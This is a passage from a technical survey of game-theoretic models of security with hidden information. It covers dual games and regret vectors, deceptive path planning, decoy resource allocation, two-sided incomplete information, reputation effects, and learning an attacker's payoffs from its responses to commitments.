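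*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2021) studies a much wider class of games, between teams whose members may know different things. It proves that a recursion on shared beliefs gives a team an optimal strategy when that team alone controls how the beliefs change. In a game with one informed attacker, the attacker alone controls the beliefs, so the recursion gives the attacker an optimal strategy.

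### The dual game

Bernard De Meyer found a way round this for repeated games in 1996, and Rosenberg extended it to stochastic games two years later. They changed the game so that the attacker chooses its own type and receives a bonus ζ(k) for choosing type k. Nobody draws the type from a prior any more, so the defender has no belief to update. The value W of this dual game satisfies

W(z, ζ) = min over τ and ζ′, max over k and a of ζ(k) + Σ τ(b) p(z′ | z, a, b) [ r(z, a, b; k) + δ( W(z′, ζ′_{a,z′}) − ζ′_{a,z′}(k) ) ],

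where the sum runs over the defender's actions b and the next states z′. The defender chooses its probabilities τ and also a new vector of bonuses, ζ′_{a,z′}, for each attacker action a and next state z′ that it might see. The difference W(z′, ζ′) − ζ′(k) is the most that type k can earn from the next stage on if the defender keeps playing this way. Choosing the new vector therefore sets a cap on each type's future earnings. The defender cannot make all the caps as low as it likes, because W rises when the bonuses do.

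The maximum covers every type and every action, so the strategy assumes nothing about how the attacker behaves. The prior matters only for the starting vector, which is the one that solves

V(z, π) = min over ζ of [ W(z, ζ) − Σ π(k) ζ(k) ].

Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove this link for a related model in which the informed player controls how the hidden part of the state changes. They call the vector the regret. Its starting entry for type k is minus the most that type k can earn against the defender's optimal strategy. At every stage the defender solves for its action probabilities and the possible next vectors, draws an action, sees what the attacker did, and moves to the matching vector.

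In the two-stage example, the defender starts with a cap of 0.5875 on each type's payoff and guards either target with equal probability. If the attacker hits A and is still inside afterwards, a thief has earned 0.5 on average, which leaves 0.0875 of its cap. Dividing by 0.675, to allow for discounting and the chance of expulsion, gives a cap of 0.13 for the last stage. A saboteur has earned nothing from A, so its cap is 0.5875/0.675, or 0.87. The defender meets both caps by guarding A with probability 0.87. A thief earns 0.59 in total whether it hits A twice or hits B first to mislead the defender.

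Kohlberg's strategy for very long games also keeps one number per type, but his numbers record past losses, while these limit future ones.

### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues built a solver on the two recursions. Their model is named after inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's payoffs from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person who knows the goal works with a machine that does not know it, and researchers can treat the two as a single decision-maker, but they cannot do this when the informed player is an opponent.

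Beliefs and vectors can take infinitely many values, so no table can hold V or W. The solver keeps a short list of beliefs with their estimated values for each state, and another list for vectors. V is concave in the belief and W is convex in the vector, so the solver can interpolate between the listed points. It alternates between improving the listed values and lengthening the lists. For each listed belief, it computes where each of the attacker's actions would move the defender's belief, and adds the result that lies furthest away.

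Each improvement requires solving a linear program. The attacker's program treats the joint probability μ(k)σ_k(a) of a type and an action as a single variable, which removes the division in Bayes' rule. It maximises V, with one constraint for each defender action that requires V to be at most the attacker's payoff against that action plus the discounted future value. The defender's program chooses τ and the next vectors to minimise W, with one constraint for each combination of attacker type and attacker action.

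The programs printed by Zhang and colleagues do not quite match the recursions. The attacker's program sums over the attacker's actions when it computes the next belief, as if the defender saw the new state but not the hit. In the two-stage example, the thief and the saboteur could then hit their own servers immediately without revealing which they are, and the program would value the game at 0.725 instead of 0.5875. The interpolation for W also gives zero whenever all the bonuses are zero, although the attacker could still earn 0.5 at the last stage of the example. If the code follows the printed programs, it solves a somewhat different game. The first discrepancy probably matters less in their experiment, where the new state usually shows which attack succeeded.

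The experiment uses attack graphs. Each node is a condition that the attacker may achieve, such as control of an account, and each arrow is an exploit leading from one condition to another. The state is the set of conditions achieved so far. At each stage, the attacker chooses exploits and the defender chooses which ones to block for that stage. An unblocked exploit succeeds with probability 0.8. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes. Each game had as many stages as nodes and ten possible aims for the attacker. The largest games had 64 states and 676 actions per side.

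Zhang and colleagues compared their defender with one that learns payoffs from records of past equilibrium play and then defends as if the current attacker had those payoffs. The attacker earned less on average against their defender. They present the size of the reduction and the running times in charts rather than as numbers.

In a small numerical example in their appendix, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery, twice. The thief earns 2/3 at the museum and 1/3 at the gallery, or half as much if the guard is there. The guard's records come from a thief with the opposite preference. If the guard trusts them and waits at the gallery both times, the thief earns 4/3 in total. If the guard instead chooses the first site by coin toss, sees the thief at the museum and waits there the second time, the thief earns 5/6 on average.

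But a thief who expects this second guard can exploit it by visiting the gallery first, for 1/4 on average, and then finding the museum unguarded, for a total of 11/12. If the guard considers the two preferences equally likely, its best plan is to go with probability 7/8 to the place the thief has just visited, which limits either type of thief to a total of 7/8.

Zhang and colleagues think their defender does better because an attacker must eventually pursue its real aim and so reveal it. This is probably part of the reason. But a guard who tosses a coin both times learns nothing and still limits the thief's payoff to 1. Not trusting the old records lowers the payoff from 4/3 to 1, while learning lowers it only from 1 to 7/8. The attack-graph experiment does not include a defender who hedges without learning, so it can't separate the two effects.

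### An attacker who hides its destination

Some games have structure that makes a general solver unnecessary. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) study an attacker that travels across a map to one of two goals, while the defender does not know which. After each move, the defender permanently assigns that stage's resources to one goal. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives.

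In equilibrium, the defender keeps track of the closest the attacker has come to the likelier goal. After each move, the defender reinforces that goal with a probability equal to the reduction in this closest distance divided by the length of the move. An attacker bound for the likelier goal then faces expected resources equal to its starting distance from that goal on every route that avoids the other goal, so deception never helps it.

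An attacker heading for the less likely goal can gain from deception. Suppose both goals are 10 steps away and the two routes share their first 6 steps. The defender spends those 6 stages reinforcing the likelier goal, so the attacker meets 4 units at its true goal instead of 10. Deception stops helping where the routes split. Another step towards the decoy adds no units at the true goal, but the attacker must then step back. That step is not progress towards the decoy, so the defender uses it to reinforce the true goal.

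On more complicated maps, the attacker's route may include a stretch where the defender randomises between the goals. The defender is willing to do this only if it believes the goals are equally likely. The attacker bound for the likelier goal creates this belief by sometimes leaving the shared route before that stretch and sometimes after it. With a prior of 60% to 40%, it leaves early with probability 1/3 and late with probability 2/3. The probability that the attacker is of this type and stays on the route is then 60% × 2/3 = 40%, equal to the probability of the other type.

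On a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and the same prior, the defender in equilibrium placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal. The average was 15 when the true goal was the more likely one, which implies 6 when it was the other. A defender who assumed that the attacker moves almost directly towards its goal, and always reinforced the goal that seemed more likely, averaged 11.0 against the same attacker.

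Rostobaya and colleagues then generated 200 maps of 20 × 20 cells at each of several obstacle densities, up to 40%. On average, deception helped the attacker less as obstacles became denser, but the benefit varied more from map to map. Obstacles helped the attacker when they lengthened the shared part of the routes and hurt it when they separated the routes early. The best plan was the direct path from some starting points. An attacker that kept both goals plausible did better than one that headed for the false goal, though neither did as well as the equilibrium strategy.

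### A defender who hides the real asset

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The defender knows which of several assets is real, and the attacker must infer this from where the defender sends resources. Both sides act at the same time, the attacker by moving one step across a map and the defender by reinforcing one asset.

A single linear program over all histories of the game computes the equilibrium. For each history, type and defender action, one variable holds the joint probability of the type and the defender's choices along that history, including any chance in the attacker's movements. The beliefs and the strategies are both ratios of these variables, so the program solves for them together. The constraints require the joint probabilities at one stage to add up to those at the stage before, and the value after each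 history to be at most what the defender gets against each of the attacker's moves. The dual gives the attacker's strategy.

Pan and colleagues solved a game on a 4 × 4 grid with two assets, only one of which is real, and a limit of 10 stages. The defender earns 1 for each stage in which it reinforces the real asset before the attacker reaches either one, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. The prior probability of being real is 20% for asset 0 and 80% for asset 1. The defender would average −20.6 if both players knew which asset was real. It averages −16.68 when only the defender knows, an improvement of 19%.

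At the first stage, a defender whose real asset is 0 reinforces it 71% of the time, and one whose real asset is 1 reinforces asset 0 as a decoy 16% of the time. An attacker who sees the defender reinforce asset 0 therefore raises its belief that asset 0 is the real one from 20% to 53%. In the path that Pan and colleagues trace, both types of defender then keep reinforcing asset 0, so the belief stays at 53% until the attacker reaches a junction.

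| At the junction | Defender's payoff if asset 0 is real | Defender's payoff if asset 1 is real | Average at a belief of 53% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker heads for asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Attacker heads for asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The attacker is indifferent between the two assets when its belief is 53%. This threshold also limits how often a defender of asset 1 can usefully use the decoy. If the defender used it more often, seeing resources go to asset 0 would be weaker evidence, the attacker's belief would stay below 53%, and the attacker would head for asset 1.

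A defender who always reinforces the real asset also gets −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker. But an attacker who knows that the defender always does this learns which asset is real from the first stage, and the defender's payoff returns to −20.6. Deception helps the defender here because it stops the attacker from relying on what it observes.

### How large a game these methods can solve

The number of types, the number of stages and the number of states affect these methods differently.

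Solvers that store beliefs need much more storage as the number of types grows. If we list beliefs in steps of 10 percentage points, two types need 11 beliefs per state, while the ten types in the attack-graph experiment would need 92,378. The point-based solver avoids this by storing only the beliefs that play seems likely to reach, so its estimates for other beliefs are rougher. Extra stages add comparatively little storage, because a discounted game needs only one set of lists however long it lasts.

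Adding stages is the main source of extra computation in linear programs over histories. If the attacker has three possible moves and the defender two assets, each stage can multiply the number of histories by six. Li and colleagues shrink the problem when only the informed player controls the state, because neither player then needs to remember the uninformed player's past actions. With two actions per player, this leaves 512 possible records of the first nine stages instead of 262,144. The reduction does not apply to the two-server game, because the defender's choice affects whether the attacker is expelled.

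*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large number of actions need not be an obstacle. It studies games of movement in which a player can accelerate in any direction and so has infinitely many actions. For games whose state changes without chance, it proves the limit on randomising mentioned earlier, which is that the informed side needs to randomise over at most one action per type, and the uninformed side over at most one more than that. The solver still has to find those actions, but the tree of possible play is much smaller.

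The main example is an American football play with 11 players on each team. Only the attacking team knows its type, which is whether it will run or throw. Even if each player's acceleration could take only ten values in each direction, ten stages would give about 10⁴⁴⁰ sequences. The new method needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences for the attacking team and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for the defending team, and it computed a solution in 30 minutes on a laptop. With five types instead of two, the attacking team's tree would have almost 10 million paths.

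The attacking team conceals its plan for half a second and then commits. Ghimire and colleagues compare this with coaches' estimates that a play becomes clear after about a second. In a simpler game, where a player races an opponent to one of two targets, theory predicts exactly when the player reveals its target. The player heads for the average of the two targets until a critical time, which depends on how easily each side can move, and then goes straight for the real one. If the critical time would fall before the start of the game, the player heads for the real target from the beginning.

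Solving from one starting position takes much less computation than solving from all of them. Solving the ten-stage race from one position took 5 minutes on a laptop. Approximating the value for every position and belief took 27.6 hours on a data-centre graphics chip, or 10.9 hours with a method that corrects the solution on a coarser time scale.

| Game | Types | State | Stages | What the method searches |
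| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack graphs | 10 | Up to 64 states | 6 to 10 | Lists of beliefs and vectors for each state |
| Football | 2 | Positions and speeds of 22 players | 10 | 1,024 paths for one side, 59,049 for the other |
| Hidden asset | 2 | 4 × 4 grid | Up to 10 | All histories |
| Hidden destination | 2 | 20 × 20 grid | Until arrival | Routes to the two goals |

The informed side's strategy is easier to compute. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* cuts the computing time for the race to under a minute by using the game's linear motion and quadratic costs. In a related game, where a drone has to land while an opponent interferes, the same method recalculates the drone's strategy in about 70 milliseconds per stage, fast enough to respond when random disturbances push the opponent off course. The uninformed side, which is the defender in most security problems,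 gains less from this method because its dual game keeps less of the linear and quadratic structure.

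## When both sides hide payoffs and interests partly overlap

Defenders usually have private payoffs too, and the two sides may want some of the same things. A ransomware gang and its victim, for example, would both prefer a paid ransom and restored files to a ruined database. Theorists have mostly studied these two complications separately.

### Two secrets in a zero-sum game

Suppose each side has two possible types, drawn independently. Let p be the defender's belief that the attacker is of its first type, and q the attacker's belief that the defender is of its first type. As before, u(p, q) is the value of a single stage when neither side uses its private knowledge. In 1971 Mertens and Zamir proved that if the payoffs never change, the value per stage approaches a limit v(p, q) as the known length of the game grows. It is the only continuous function that satisfies both

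v = cav_p min(v, u) and v = vex_q max(v, u).

Here cav_p is the concave envelope in p, as in the one-sided theorem, and vex_q is the convex envelope in q, the largest function convex in q that lies at or below the original. Where u is less than v, an attacker who hides its type earns less than the value of the game, so it has to reveal something about its type. Where u is greater than v, the defender has to reveal something about its own. If the defender has only one type, the pair reduces to Aumann and Maschler's v = cav u.

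For example, suppose the attacker has toolkit 1 or 2 and the defender's network runs system 1 or 2. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own number. At each stage the attacker hits server A or B, and the defender picks one of two settings for each server. A hit on A has no effect if the numbers match, and a hit on B has no effect if they differ. Otherwise the attacker gains 1 under one setting and loses 1 under the other, and the toolkit determines which setting gives the gain.

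If neither side uses its knowledge, the defender picks the setting that is worse for the attacker on average. The attacker's average loss is then |p − q| from a hit on A and |1 − p − q| from a hit on B. The attacker chooses the target with the smaller loss, so u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|), which is zero at even priors.

In a long game of known length, the value to the attacker at even priors is −1/8 per stage. The defender can do better than zero by revealing a little about its system, which moves q to 1/4 or 3/4. If the attacker still hid its toolkit, it would lose 1/4 per stage, so it also reveals a little, which moves p to 3/8 or 5/8. Both sides then stop revealing, and the attacker loses 1/8 per stage. If the attacker revealed more, the defender would gain by revealing more too.

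If nobody knows the length, neither side loses by waiting, and each would like the other to finish revealing first. The attacker loses 1/2 per stage if it never uses its toolkit, once the defender starts to use its knowledge of the system. It also loses 1/2 if it uses the toolkit openly, because the defender then hides the system. The attacker's best plan moves p to 1/4 or 3/4 and guarantees −1/4. The defender can guarantee only zero, because whatever q it ends up with, the attacker can move p to q or 1 − q, where one server is harmless. Neither side can guarantee the limit of −1/8, so the infinite game has no value.

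*Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* points out that when both players have private payoffs, even the attacker cannot use the recursion on beliefs, because updating beliefs requires knowing both players' strategies. Each player needs its own dual game, as the uninformed defender did when only the attacker's payoffs were private.

Long games can be easier when types change. Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, let each side's type follow its own random process. They prove that a limit value exists. If the processes never leave any type behind for good and have no fixed cycle, this value solves the same pair of equations with a different u. If every type can also eventually turn into every other, each side can guarantee the limit without knowing the game's length. To do so, it ignores its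 type until the opponent's belief has drifted back to the long-run odds, plays an optimal strategy for a long block of stages, and repeats. Neither side gains by waiting for the other to reveal its type, because old revelations go out of date.

A changing shared state makes the problem harder. Ziliotto had earlier found a stochastic game with public signals about the state whose values do not converge. The 2021 paper proves that the values do converge if both players see the state, their types are fixed, and the state can change only once. The proof rounds the players' beliefs to a finite grid so that the rounding errors average to zero. The accumulated error is then small compared with the total distance the beliefs travel, and some nearly optimal strategies keep this distance bounded. The theorem covers the two-server and archive games even if the defender also has a secret. When both sides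 have secrets, it does not give either side a strategy that works for every game length.

### Long-run payoffs when each side knows its own

Games that are not zero-sum usually have many equilibrium payoffs. In 1985, Sergiu Hart described the set of these payoffs for repeated games without discounting in which only one player has private information. His result covers games where the uninformed player's payoff also depends on the hidden type. In these games, the players may alternate indefinitely between revealing information and jointly drawing lots to decide what to do next.

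Jonathan Shalev found a much simpler description in 1994 for games in which each player knows its own payoffs. Every equilibrium payoff is also the payoff of an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals its type at the start and the two sides then follow a fixed schedule for that type. The schedules must meet three conditions:

- The uninformed player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
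- The uninformed player has a punishment that would hold every type to no more than its scheduled payoff, even without knowing the type.
- No type prefers another type's schedule.

The encryption game can illustrate these conditions. Suppose it repeats every week, and the attacker is either a thief or a saboteur. Their payoffs differ only when the attacker encrypts and the defender cuts the power, because this ruins the data, which the saboteur wants. Each cell gives the payoffs of the thief, the saboteur and the defender, in that order.

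| | Defender keeps running | Defender cuts the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker encrypts | 3, 3, −3 | −1, 2, −5 |
| Attacker withdraws | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

A truce, in which the attacker withdraws and the defender keeps running, gives the thief 1. The threat of cutting the power forever sustains the truce, because the thief would then get at most 0. The saboteur would get 2 if the power were cut forever, so its schedule must give it at least 2.

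If the saboteur encrypted every second week while the machines kept running, it would average 2 and the defender would lose 1.5. But the thief would also average 2 on this schedule, so it would pose as a saboteur. A three-week cycle prevents this. The saboteur encrypts one week while the machines run and one week with the power cut, and the third week is a truce. The saboteur still averages 2, but the thief would average only 1. The defender accepts the power cut only because a thief dislikes it more than a saboteur does. The defender loses about 2.67 on this cycle, which is still less than the 3 it could hold its losses to on its own.

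Discounting changes which payoffs are possible, in a way that depends on the players' relative patience. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) summarises a 2003 result by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas. When the informed player is far more patient than its opponent, Shalev's conditions remain necessary, but some payoffs that meet them cannot be achieved. When the two are equally patient, Cripps and Thomas proved a result like the folk theorem, so a small chance that the other side has different payoffs rules out very little. The folk theorem says that patient players can sustain almost any payoffs above what each can guarantee itself.

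Marcin Pęski studied the case in which both players discount the future but are very patient. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) summarises his result that, with one informed player, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one with finitely many rounds of revelation. His 2014 paper also covers many games with several informed players, and shows that discounting usually allows more equilibrium payoffs than the undiscounted setting of Hart and Shalev.

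Pei considers the opposite extreme, where a patient player with private payoffs meets a series of opponents who each play once. His example is a seller and buyers, but a ransomware gang and its victims fit the same game. Each victim sees what happened to earlier ones before deciding whether to pay. A gang that receives a payment earns 1 if it keeps the files locked and 1 − θ if it restores them. Only the gang knows its cost θ, and every type is tempted to cheat.

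Suppose a victim gains as much by paying and recovering its files as it loses by paying and getting nothing, so it pays if it thinks the chance of restoration is at least 50%. A gang that could commit to a restoration rate would restore files half the time and earn 1 − θ/2 per victim. Without commitment, a gang earns at most 1 − θ per victim if everybody knows its restoration cost θ. Victims pay only if the gang might restore the files, so restoring them after every payment must be among its best plans, and that plan never earns more than 1 − θ per victim.

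Uncertainty about θ raises this limit for every type except the one with the lowest cost. With possible costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the low-cost gang still earns at most 0.8, which is 8/9 of its commitment payoff of 0.9. Pei proves that the same fraction applies to every type, so the high-cost gang can earn up to 8/9 of 0.7, or about 0.62, instead of 0.4. The fraction depends on the lowest possible cost but not on how likely victims think that cost is. In the equilibria Pei constructs, the high-cost gang cheats some victims and then restores files for others to rebuild its reputation. There are also equilibria in which nobody ever pays.

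### Reputation

In 1978 Selten described a puzzle about a chain store that faces a known number of would-be competitors, one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than accommodating it. The store therefore has no reason to fight the last competitor, so fighting the second-to-last would not deter the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But most people would expect a store with a hundred rivals to fight the early ones.

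David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the puzzle in 1982 by adding a small chance that the defender is a type that always fights. Suppose a defender faces 100 intruders in turn, and each intruder earns 1/2 if the defender lets it go, loses 1/2 if the defender fights, and earns 0 by staying away. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an intruder stays away if the chance that the defender always fights is more than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of intruders left, including itself. If that chance is 1% at the start, the first 94 stay away, because even an ordinary defender would fight them so that later intruders still think it might be the type that always fights.

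Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a reputation of this kind protects a patient player in every Nash equilibrium of an endless game. Suppose a new attacker arrives each night and sees everything the defender has done. The defender can trace intruders that night, which lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and does not reduce the damage of 4 from an attack. The attacker gains 1 if untraced but loses 1 if traced.

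| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender traces | −5 | −1 |
| Defender does not trace | −4 | 0 |

The defender always loses 1 less by not tracing, so in a single night it doesn't trace, the attacker attacks, and the defender loses 4. If the defender could commit to tracing, it would lose only 1.

Now let attackers think there is a 1% chance that the defender is a committed type who always traces, and let an ordinary defender imitate that type. An attacker attacks only if it thinks the chance of tracing is at most 1/2. When the defender then traces, the probability of the committed type at least doubles by Bayes' rule. After six traced attacks that probability is at least 64%, so nobody attacks again. In the worst case, the six attacks come first and the defender's discounted average payoff is −1 − 4(1 − δ⁶).

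| Defender's discount factor | Chance of committed type | Most attacks | Defender's payoff is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1% | 6 | −2.87 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6 | −1.23 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 6 | −1.02 |
| 0.99 | One in a million | 19 | −1.70 |

The defender can always imitate a committed type, so no equilibrium can give it less than imitation would. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) notes that without committed types, a patient player can end up with any payoff in a range, which here runs from −4 to −1. If attackers believe there is even a small chance that the defender is committed, only the top of that range remains. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) derives a similar lower bound on the payoff for a fixed discount factor, where the player imitates the best of several committed types.

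Olivier Gossner extended the count in 2011 to attackers who see only noisy evidence. His bound uses relative entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) recounts that the bound limits the total prediction error attackers can make when the defender imitates the committed type. If that type has a 1% chance, the limit is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. Each attack in the example adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, which again allows six attacks. If attackers see only a report about tracing that is right 80% of the time, each attack adds at least 0.19, and the defender may suffer about 24 attacks on average.

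The same arithmetic applies if the defender imitates a type that traces only some of the time, which would require less tracing. If attackers give a 1% chance to a type that traces on 75% of nights, the defender may suffer 35 attacks, but tracing then lowers its payoff by an average of only 0.75 per night. With δ = 0.999, its payoff is at least −0.89, better than the −1.03 that the same method guarantees for always tracing. Imitating a type that traces on 60% of nights guarantees only −1.42, because attackers need about 230 attacks to be sure that the tracing rate is 60% and not 50%. Muthukumar and Sahai found the same trade-off for commitments that the follower sees only a few times.

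The bound depends on what attackers can observe. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, short-lived players also learn from one another's choices. The evidence gained per period can then shrink towards zero as the long-lived player becomes more patient, in which case the argument gives no guarantee. Pei raises a similar problem for games in which players move in turn. If no victim ever pays, a gang cannot show that it would have restored the files. The chain store avoids this problem because the only time it cannot show its type is when nobody enters, which is the outcome it wants.

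A committed type also needs to be plausible. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), the patient player announces an action and builds a reputation for keeping its word, so its opponents need not believe in a type that always plays one particular action. The patient player gets nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if opponents are slightly unsure which actions are feasible in the current period, but it gets a low payoff in some equilibria if every action is always feasible.

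### Patient attackers

The counting argument assumes that an attacker attacks only when it doubts that the defender will trace that night. An attacker that returns every night may attack even when it is certain the defender will trace, because it hopes to wear the defender down. Tracing then doesn't surprise the attacker, so its belief about the defender stays the same.

Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that reputation can still work if the defender is sufficiently more patient than the attacker and the committed action holds the attacker to no more than it can guarantee itself. Tracing meets the second condition, because the attacker's best response is to stay away and earn 0.

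We can extend the count to this case. An attacker can always stay away, so whenever it attacks, it must expect a total of at least 0. Let δ be its discount factor, and x the probability it gives to the defender failing to trace at least once in the next M nights. In units where the discount weights add up to one, its total is at most x + (1 − x)(δᴹ − (1 − δ)). This is at least 0 only if 1/(1 − x) is at least 1 + (1 − δ) − δᴹ. If the defender does trace for all M nights, the probability of the committed type typically rises by at least that factor. Choosing M to give the tightest bound, and starting from a 1% chance of a committed type, we get:

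| Attacker's discount factor | Most attacks, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.9 | About 2,200 |
| 0.99 | About 350,000 |

Against an attacker with a discount factor of 0.5, a defender with a discount factor of 0.99 is guaranteed a payoff of only −2.35. If the attacker's discount factor is 0.9, this lower bound falls below −4 and is useless. When both sides are equally patient, Cripps and Thomas's result applies, and a small chance of a committed type need not protect the defender. This is discouraging for defenders who face state-sponsored intruders, since those attackers are the most likely to be patient.

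### Reputation in the laboratory

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the Kreps–Wilson theory on human players in 1988. In their lending game, one borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see how the borrower had treated earlier lenders. Most borrowers had payoffs that favoured keeping the money, but in some sessions one in three had payoffs that favoured repaying, and the lenders knew this proportion.

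Lenders usually lent in the early rounds and became more cautious towards the end. Borrowers with a reason to default mostly repaid at first and defaulted late, much as the equilibrium predicts. The theory fitted the timing better if it assumed that players behaved as though about 17% of these borrowers would repay anyway. Lenders seem to have brought their own beliefs about honesty to the laboratory, so the experimenter did not fully control the prior. The borrowers faced a fixed number of one-time opponents, so the experiment does not test reputation against a patient opponent.

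### Making such games computable

Searching directly for equilibria is impractical even in small games. If each player has two types and two actions, and each stage has four possible public outcomes, then over three stages each player has 2⁴² pure strategies, about four trillion.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaces each player with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players know. The coordinator chooses a prescription, such as "hit A if you are a thief and B if you are a saboteur", and the player applies it to its private information. The two coordinators know the same things, so the game between them has no private information, and its state is the shared belief about what is hidden from either player. Working backwards from the last stage, we solve a one-stage Bayesian game for each possible belief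 at each stage, at most 21 games in the small example.

The method requires the shared belief to depend only on what both players have seen, not on the strategies they used. A game meets this condition if chance redraws the types at every stage with probabilities that depend only on the last public state and actions. In one of Nayyar and colleagues' cases, the belief takes only three values after the first stage, however long the game lasts. A hidden aim that never changes violates the condition, because what a hit on A reveals about the aim depends on the attacker's strategy.

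The method then fails because, if the thief secretly departs from the expected strategy, the defender keeps updating its belief as if nothing had changed. The thief's best plan now depends on both the defender's mistaken belief and the correct one, so a single shared belief no longer works as the state. Teams do not have this problem because their members want the same thing and can agree on prescriptions beforehand.

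Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, drop the condition and make the rule for updating beliefs part of the solution. At each stage and each belief, they look for prescriptions that are optimal when everyone updates on the assumption that the players follow those same prescriptions. The defender keeps using this rule even if the attacker departs from the prescriptions, and the equilibrium must make such departures unprofitable. They also discuss hidden payoffs that directly matter only to their owner, which the opponent still wants to learn to predict what the owner will do. This approach is more general, but a solution may not exist at every step, and they prove existence only for a subclass of games.

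*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) studies games without a fixed end and lets players remember only the most recent information. An equilibrium of this limited-memory game is nearly an equilibrium of the original if the influence of old information fades. The result assumes Nayyar and colleagues' condition on beliefs, so it does not cover permanent types. Fading is also a poor assumption for such types, since a hit on A a hundred nights ago may be as informative about a permanent aim as one last night.

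### A chemical plant with two hidden types

In *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Huang and Zhu (2019) applied a two-sided model to an industrial plant. A user of the plant's network is either an attacker or a legitimate employee, and the defender is either sophisticated or primitive. Interests overlap because the defender gains when a legitimate user can work without obstruction. Each side's payoff can depend on both types, so a side may not know its own payoffs.

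The game has three stages, and both sides see the state at each one:

| Stage | User's choice | Defender's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Write to employees, managers or fake staff profiles | Train employees, managers or nobody |
| Access | Seek higher privileges or do nothing | Permit or restrict them |
| Plant | Send sensor commands with or without encryption | Monitor selectively or completely |

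The state records, for example, whether the user has reached an employee's computer, a manager's computer or a quarantine area. An attacker who reaches the last stage falsifies sensor readings to make the plant less profitable without setting off an alarm. Huang and Zhu estimated the damage with a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test model of a chemical plant, but assumed the form of the other payoffs.

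Huang and Zhu's algorithm starts with a guess at the beliefs. It works backwards through the stages to find each type's best strategy given those beliefs, then forwards to update the beliefs given those strategies, and repeats. It stops when no type can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Huang and Zhu report that it converges quickly in their case study but do not prove that it always converges. Players update their beliefs from the state alone and ignore which actions led to it, which limits the computation.

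When the last stage is considered alone, the attacker attacks less once it thinks the defender is more likely to be sophisticated than primitive. A primitive defender that passes for a sophisticated one can therefore monitor less. Over all three stages, a sophisticated defender earned up to 56% more than a primitive one. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowered the attacker's by up to 38%.

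The defender did best when both sides knew each other's types. Not knowing the user's type cost a sophisticated defender up to $55,570, and hiding its own type as well reduced that cost to $35,570. This is a reduction of 36%, though Huang and Zhu report it as 64%, which is the share of the cost that remained. They say the main difficulty of their approach is working out each side's payoffs and possible actions at every stage.

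## Learning an opponent's payoffs without a reliable prior

Huang and Zhu could estimate the damage to their plant with a simulator, but they had to assume the form of the other payoffs. Most defenders know even less about an attacker, and any prior they choose is a guess. They can still try to infer the attacker's payoffs from its choices.

### Trying out commitments

A defender who commits to guarding each server with a fixed probability can use attacks to learn about the attacker's payoffs. In one stage of the two-server game, let v_A and v_B be the attacker's unknown gains from successful attacks on A and B, and let a failed attack earn nothing. If the defender guards A with probability x and the attacker knows x, the attacker chooses A when (1 − x)v_A is more than xv_B. An attack on A therefore shows that v_A/v_B is at least x/(1 − x), and an attack on B shows that it is at most that.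 The attacker switches targets at x* = v_A/(v_A + v_B), so a defender who finds x* knows v_A/v_B.

The defender can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. Here the attacker values A twice as much as B, which puts the border at 2/3:

| Defender guards A | Attacker hits | What this shows about v_A/v_B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | A | At least 1 |
| 75% | B | At most 3 |
| 62.5% | A | At least 1.67 |
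| 68.75% | B | At most 2.2 |

If the defender again loses 4 from a hit on A and 1 from a hit on B, stopping here and guarding A 68.75% of the time gives it an expected loss of 0.69 per stage, compared with 0.67 under the best commitment.

The attacker's responses reveal only the ratio of its two values, because an attacker with values of 20 and 10 behaves exactly like one with values of 2 and 1. The ratio is all the defender needs to choose its odds. The search can find the ratio exactly if the values are not too finely graded. For example, if both are whole numbers from 1 to 10, every possible border is a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, so two different borders are at least 1/380 apart. Nine halvings leave an interval of length 1/512, which can contain only one possible border.

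### How many trials a larger game needs

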